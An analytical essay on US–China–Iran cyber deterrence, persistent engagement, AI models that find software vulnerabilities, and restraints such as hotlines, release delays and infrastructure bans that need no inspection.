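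The plan was meant to give President Obama an option short of full-scale war. His advisers feared that Israel would bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the conflict. In January 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had warned the White House that its senior officials had not begun to discuss how to respond to Iranian aggression.

American intelligence agencies prepared a separate attack on Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The malware would have destroyed the plant's electronics suddenly and obviously, whereas Stuxnet had gradually worn out centrifuges at Natanz. The government set both plans aside after Iran slowed its enrichment and signed the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which it removed two-thirds of the centrifuges at Fordo.

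Nitro Zeus could hardly have deterred Iran, because Iran did not know about it. Iran knew about Stuxnet and may have suspected that the United States had more such weapons, but no public evidence shows that this suspicion affected its decisions. The United States did not carry out Nitro Zeus because the conflict it was planned for did not happen.

The planners were cautious because they understood only roughly how Iran's networks fitted together, could not predict the harm to civilians, and knew that a power grid is easier to switch off than to restart. These doubts would be greater for an attack on China, which has better defences and can retaliate more severely.

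### Where restraint failed

States have been less restrained when one side was much weaker or a war had already begun. During the American operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, US Cyber Command reportedly helped clear a path for special forces. President Trump said this included blacking out much of Caracas. In *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, Matthew Ferren, a former US cyber official, takes this as evidence that cyberattacks work best when they support conventional forces.

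Iran is the opposite case, a weaker state that attacked a stronger one. In July 2026, at least 12 American states reported attacks on water and wastewater utilities, some of which lost control of their equipment and then water pressure. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) attributes the attacks to hackers backed by Iran and cites a Telegraph report that Iranian hackers also shut down a British power plant for four days in August.

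America's far superior cyber forces did not prevent these attacks. The war in Iran that year may explain why. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, only the punishment that an attack would add deters the attacker. If Iran expected to be punished anyway, hacking a water utility may have added little to that punishment. The same would be true of a state that believed its rival was already sabotaging its AI projects.

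### Persistent engagement

Since 2018, American cyber forces have followed a doctrine called persistent engagement, which relies on constant activity in and around rivals' networks instead of threats. Its main theorists, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, argue that the United States lost ground after it adopted a cyber strategy based on deterrence and restraint in 2011.

Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, gives two reasons why deterrence is poorly suited to cyberspace. Deterrence uses the threat of force to prevent contact between opponents, but connected networks make contact unavoidable. It also requires attribution, which skilled hackers can frustrate. A state that holds back until there is a clear attack therefore lets its rivals gain a little at a time.

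Under persistent engagement, American teams look for rivals' hackers abroad, study how they work, and share what they learn so that the owners of vulnerable systems can protect them. The teams also disrupt operations before they reach American networks. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, mention a team that worked in Montenegro before the 2020 American election to improve American defences. They also mention that in March 2022 the FBI dismantled a large network of hijacked devices that Russia controlled but had not yet activated against American interests.

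Persistent engagement resembles deterrence by denial, except that it is supposed to work even if the rival keeps trying. Fischerkeller and his co-authors accept that it may discourage some attacks over time, but they do not want it judged by that. The military has been less strict about the distinction. According to the Internet Governance Project, Cyber Command's 2018 vision made deterring aggression one of the aims of persistent engagement.

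Under the doctrine, deterrence may still prevent cyberattacks that do as much harm as an armed attack, but it does not prevent smaller operations. This fits the record well, since China, Russia and the United States have kept breaking into one another's networks but have not caused blackouts in one another's cities.

Sabotage of AI may also be hard to deter, because threats have worked least well against attacks that fall below the level of an armed attack. An attack that burned down a data centre might reach that level, but one that quietly spoiled a training run probably would not.

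The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* argues that persistent engagement has not turned everyday hacking into crises, as critics had expected it to. But Fischerkeller and colleagues share Healey and Jervis's caution about that evidence, because no state had used cyber operations in a military crisis with a nuclear-armed equal.

### Is there a credible American deterrent?

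*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, finds that American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. It also finds that American operations have interrupted individual campaigns but done little to reduce China's overall capacity. China can therefore threaten systems that the United States needs to govern and fight, and the United States has neither the defences nor the credible deterrent to make China stop.

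Ferren's earlier article explains why disruption works less well against China than it did against terrorists and criminals. Access to Chinese networks is scarce because China filters traffic at its borders, requires network operators to meet security rules, and increasingly uses its own technology. When the United States shuts down one group's equipment, the work moves to another of China's many contractors. An example from August 2026 supports this. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Justice Department seized hacking platforms belonging to a contractor that had worked for China's security ministry and armed forces. The group behind the platforms had been active since May 2018, eight years before the seizure.

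In Ferren's view, threats fail for different reasons. China regards spying and preparing for war as essential, so stopping it would take severe penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of access to American markets. American leaders have seldom been willing to impose these over hacking. The basic condition for deterrence is therefore not met, because China gains a lot, usually faces a light penalty, and is unlikely to face a heavier one.

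Adam Segal argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* that President Trump has made the threat harder to believe. After meeting President Xi in May 2026, Trump told reporters what he had said about hacking: "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". Segal thinks this undermines deterrence by treating the two countries' actions as equivalent. The remark may also have worked as a boast about hidden capabilities, but it did not tell China which of its actions would bring a response.

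The Council's conclusion is convincing about intrusion, because China kept intruding after repeated American protests. It is less convincing if it means that China would feel free to use its access. Shutting down a water system is a different act from preparing to do so, and the United States could respond to a shutdown with far more than indictments, a threat China has not tested.

Ferren and colleagues recommend sharing more information about Chinese campaigns, imposing harsher consequences for them, strengthening infrastructure and rebuilding the government's cyber agencies. They expect these measures to limit the damage from each intrusion, but not to keep Chinese hackers out. *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* also puts defence first, on the grounds that a country can threaten others more credibly when it has less to fear from their response. It proposes using AI to model American infrastructure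 and find the weaknesses that matter most.

The US government has so far leaned toward offense over defense. Ferren describes how CISA's staff and budget were cut while officials were promising more offensive operations. The White House's 2026 cyber strategy had four pages of substance, about a seventh the length of its predecessor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Reactions to AI-found vulnerabilities

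Anthropic shared Mythos Preview mainly with American companies. In June 2026, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, complained that American organisations could now use the model to search Chinese systems for flaws, while China could not even look at it. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that a Chinese equivalent would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

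Zhou has a commercial interest in the idea, since 360 could help build such a model, but his fear of one-way transparency is reasonable. If American agencies know more about the flaws in Chinese systems than China does, China may overestimate its own strength, which is the danger Gartzke and Lindsay describe.

The nuclear comparison is less apt because a model that finds vulnerabilities is closer to a factory than to a weapon, and owning one does not guarantee the ability to retaliate after an attack. Such a model would help China most by finding flaws in Chinese software. That would improve stability even if China never used the model to threaten anyone, although it would also find flaws in American software.

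In a September article, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and warned that some countries could now find vulnerabilities in bulk and link them into complete attacks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and left out China's own operations. Chen did not threaten retaliation either, and his article reads more like a case for stronger defences at home than a message of deterrence.

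American policy has been mixed. In early June, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government test new models for 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). In mid-September he announced a new agency, AI Force, in response to industry leaders who wanted to slow AI development.

In early July, hackers used a system of up to eight AI agents to attack Taiwan's government over four days. The system mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit or report any disruption. Lee expects such cases to become harder to attribute because Chinese AI companies, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report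 misuse of their models.

None of these incidents is known to have damaged an AI project. That is weak evidence of restraint, since such damage can be mistaken for an engineering fault. The temptation to sabotage AI projects may also be growing. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American AI.

### The limits so far

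China and the United States have accepted limits as promises, without inspections. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own industry. Ferren judges that the agreement did not hold. It also would not have covered Volt Typhoon, because it did not restrict ordinary espionage or preparation for sabotage.

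In the same year, a United Nations group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts endorsed a voluntary norm against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure by cyber means. Because the norm is worded in terms of damage, a state can establish access to a rival's power grid and still claim to comply as long as it does not cut the power.

AI has become a separate subject of talks between the United States and China. Under President Biden, the two countries agreed that only humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but they held just one official meeting devoted to AI. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to reopen the dialogue. In September they met in Washington and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, which both governments confirmed (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). They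 also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November, the week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command of them, and to alert each other to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. These aims could reduce accidents and misunderstandings, but they fall well short of Mazarr's proposal that the two countries promise not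 to attack each other's AI progress.

### Why missile treaties are a poor model

Missile treaties work because missiles are large, last for years and remain usable after an inspector has looked at them. Exploits have none of these properties. A state can copy an exploit in seconds, so destroying it in front of inspectors doesn't prove that the state has given it up. An inspector who confirmed that an exploit was real would also learn which flaw to patch.

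A limit on the number of exploits would also mean little because, as Ferren points out, no "cyber missile" works against every system. Volt Typhoon relied heavily on stolen passwords, which a treaty on exploits would not cover. A ban on searching for vulnerabilities would do more harm than good, because software makers have to search for flaws to fix them.

Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date. A state that destroyed every exploit it had and then made two a week would have 26 by the next quarterly inspection. Verifying a treaty limit requires proof that a state holds no more than a certain number of exploits, but publishing hashes of secret exploits, as described earlier, can prove only a minimum.

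### Restraints that need no inspectors

Some restraints do not depend on knowing what a rival has in store. The table compares four of them.

| Restraint | What a rival can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to leave certain targets alone | Whether intruders are in its own networks | Intruders can stay hidden for years |
| Keeping a hotline | Whether the other side answers | A saboteur can lie |
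| Telling software makers about flaws | Whether the patches appear and work | The state may keep its best exploits |
| Delaying the release of a powerful model while others patch | When defenders and the public get access | The government may use the model in the meantime |

An agreement not to break into certain targets is easier to enforce when it covers many of them. Suppose each network's owner has a 20% chance per year of finding an intruder. A state that broke into 20 water utilities would have a 99% chance of being caught at least once within a year, compared with 49% if it broke into three AI laboratories. Laboratories may search more carefully than water utilities, but they are also likely to face more careful intruders. A promise to stay out of civilian infrastructure would therefore be easier to enforce than a promise to stay out of AI projects.

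A ban limited to attacks on civilian infrastructure would be easier to agree on, because supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain open to sabotage but have no need for anyone to threaten hospitals and reservoirs. *Before parity* proposes that the United States renounce attacks on civilian infrastructure and demand the same of China. The agreement would have to forbid hidden access as well as damage, or it would repeat the gap in the UN norm. Both countries would then have to give up preparations that their armed forces value, so there is good reason to doubt they would comply.

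A hotline requires much less of states. It cannot prove who attacked a laboratory, since guilty and innocent governments would both deny responsibility, but an innocent government could use it to hand over evidence or offer to help investigate. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host further channels in case official talks stall.

A delay before release would address part of Zhou's complaint. *Before parity* calls for a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses an agreed threshold, and for China to promise the same in case it takes the lead. A 30-day delay, the length of the American testing period, would leave many systems exposed because patching often takes three months. A delay would also not reassure China about the American government, which already has access to Mythos.

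The same essay therefore suggests letting some important Chinese companies have their software tested by Anthropic's engineers, who would limit how much the companies could use the model. China would have to let an American company examine sensitive code, and the United States would have to give up some potential ways into Chinese systems. The essay also doubts that a serious conversation about controlling these models is possible until China has comparable ones. If so, each country will be most willing to negotiate when it no longer has an advantage to protect.
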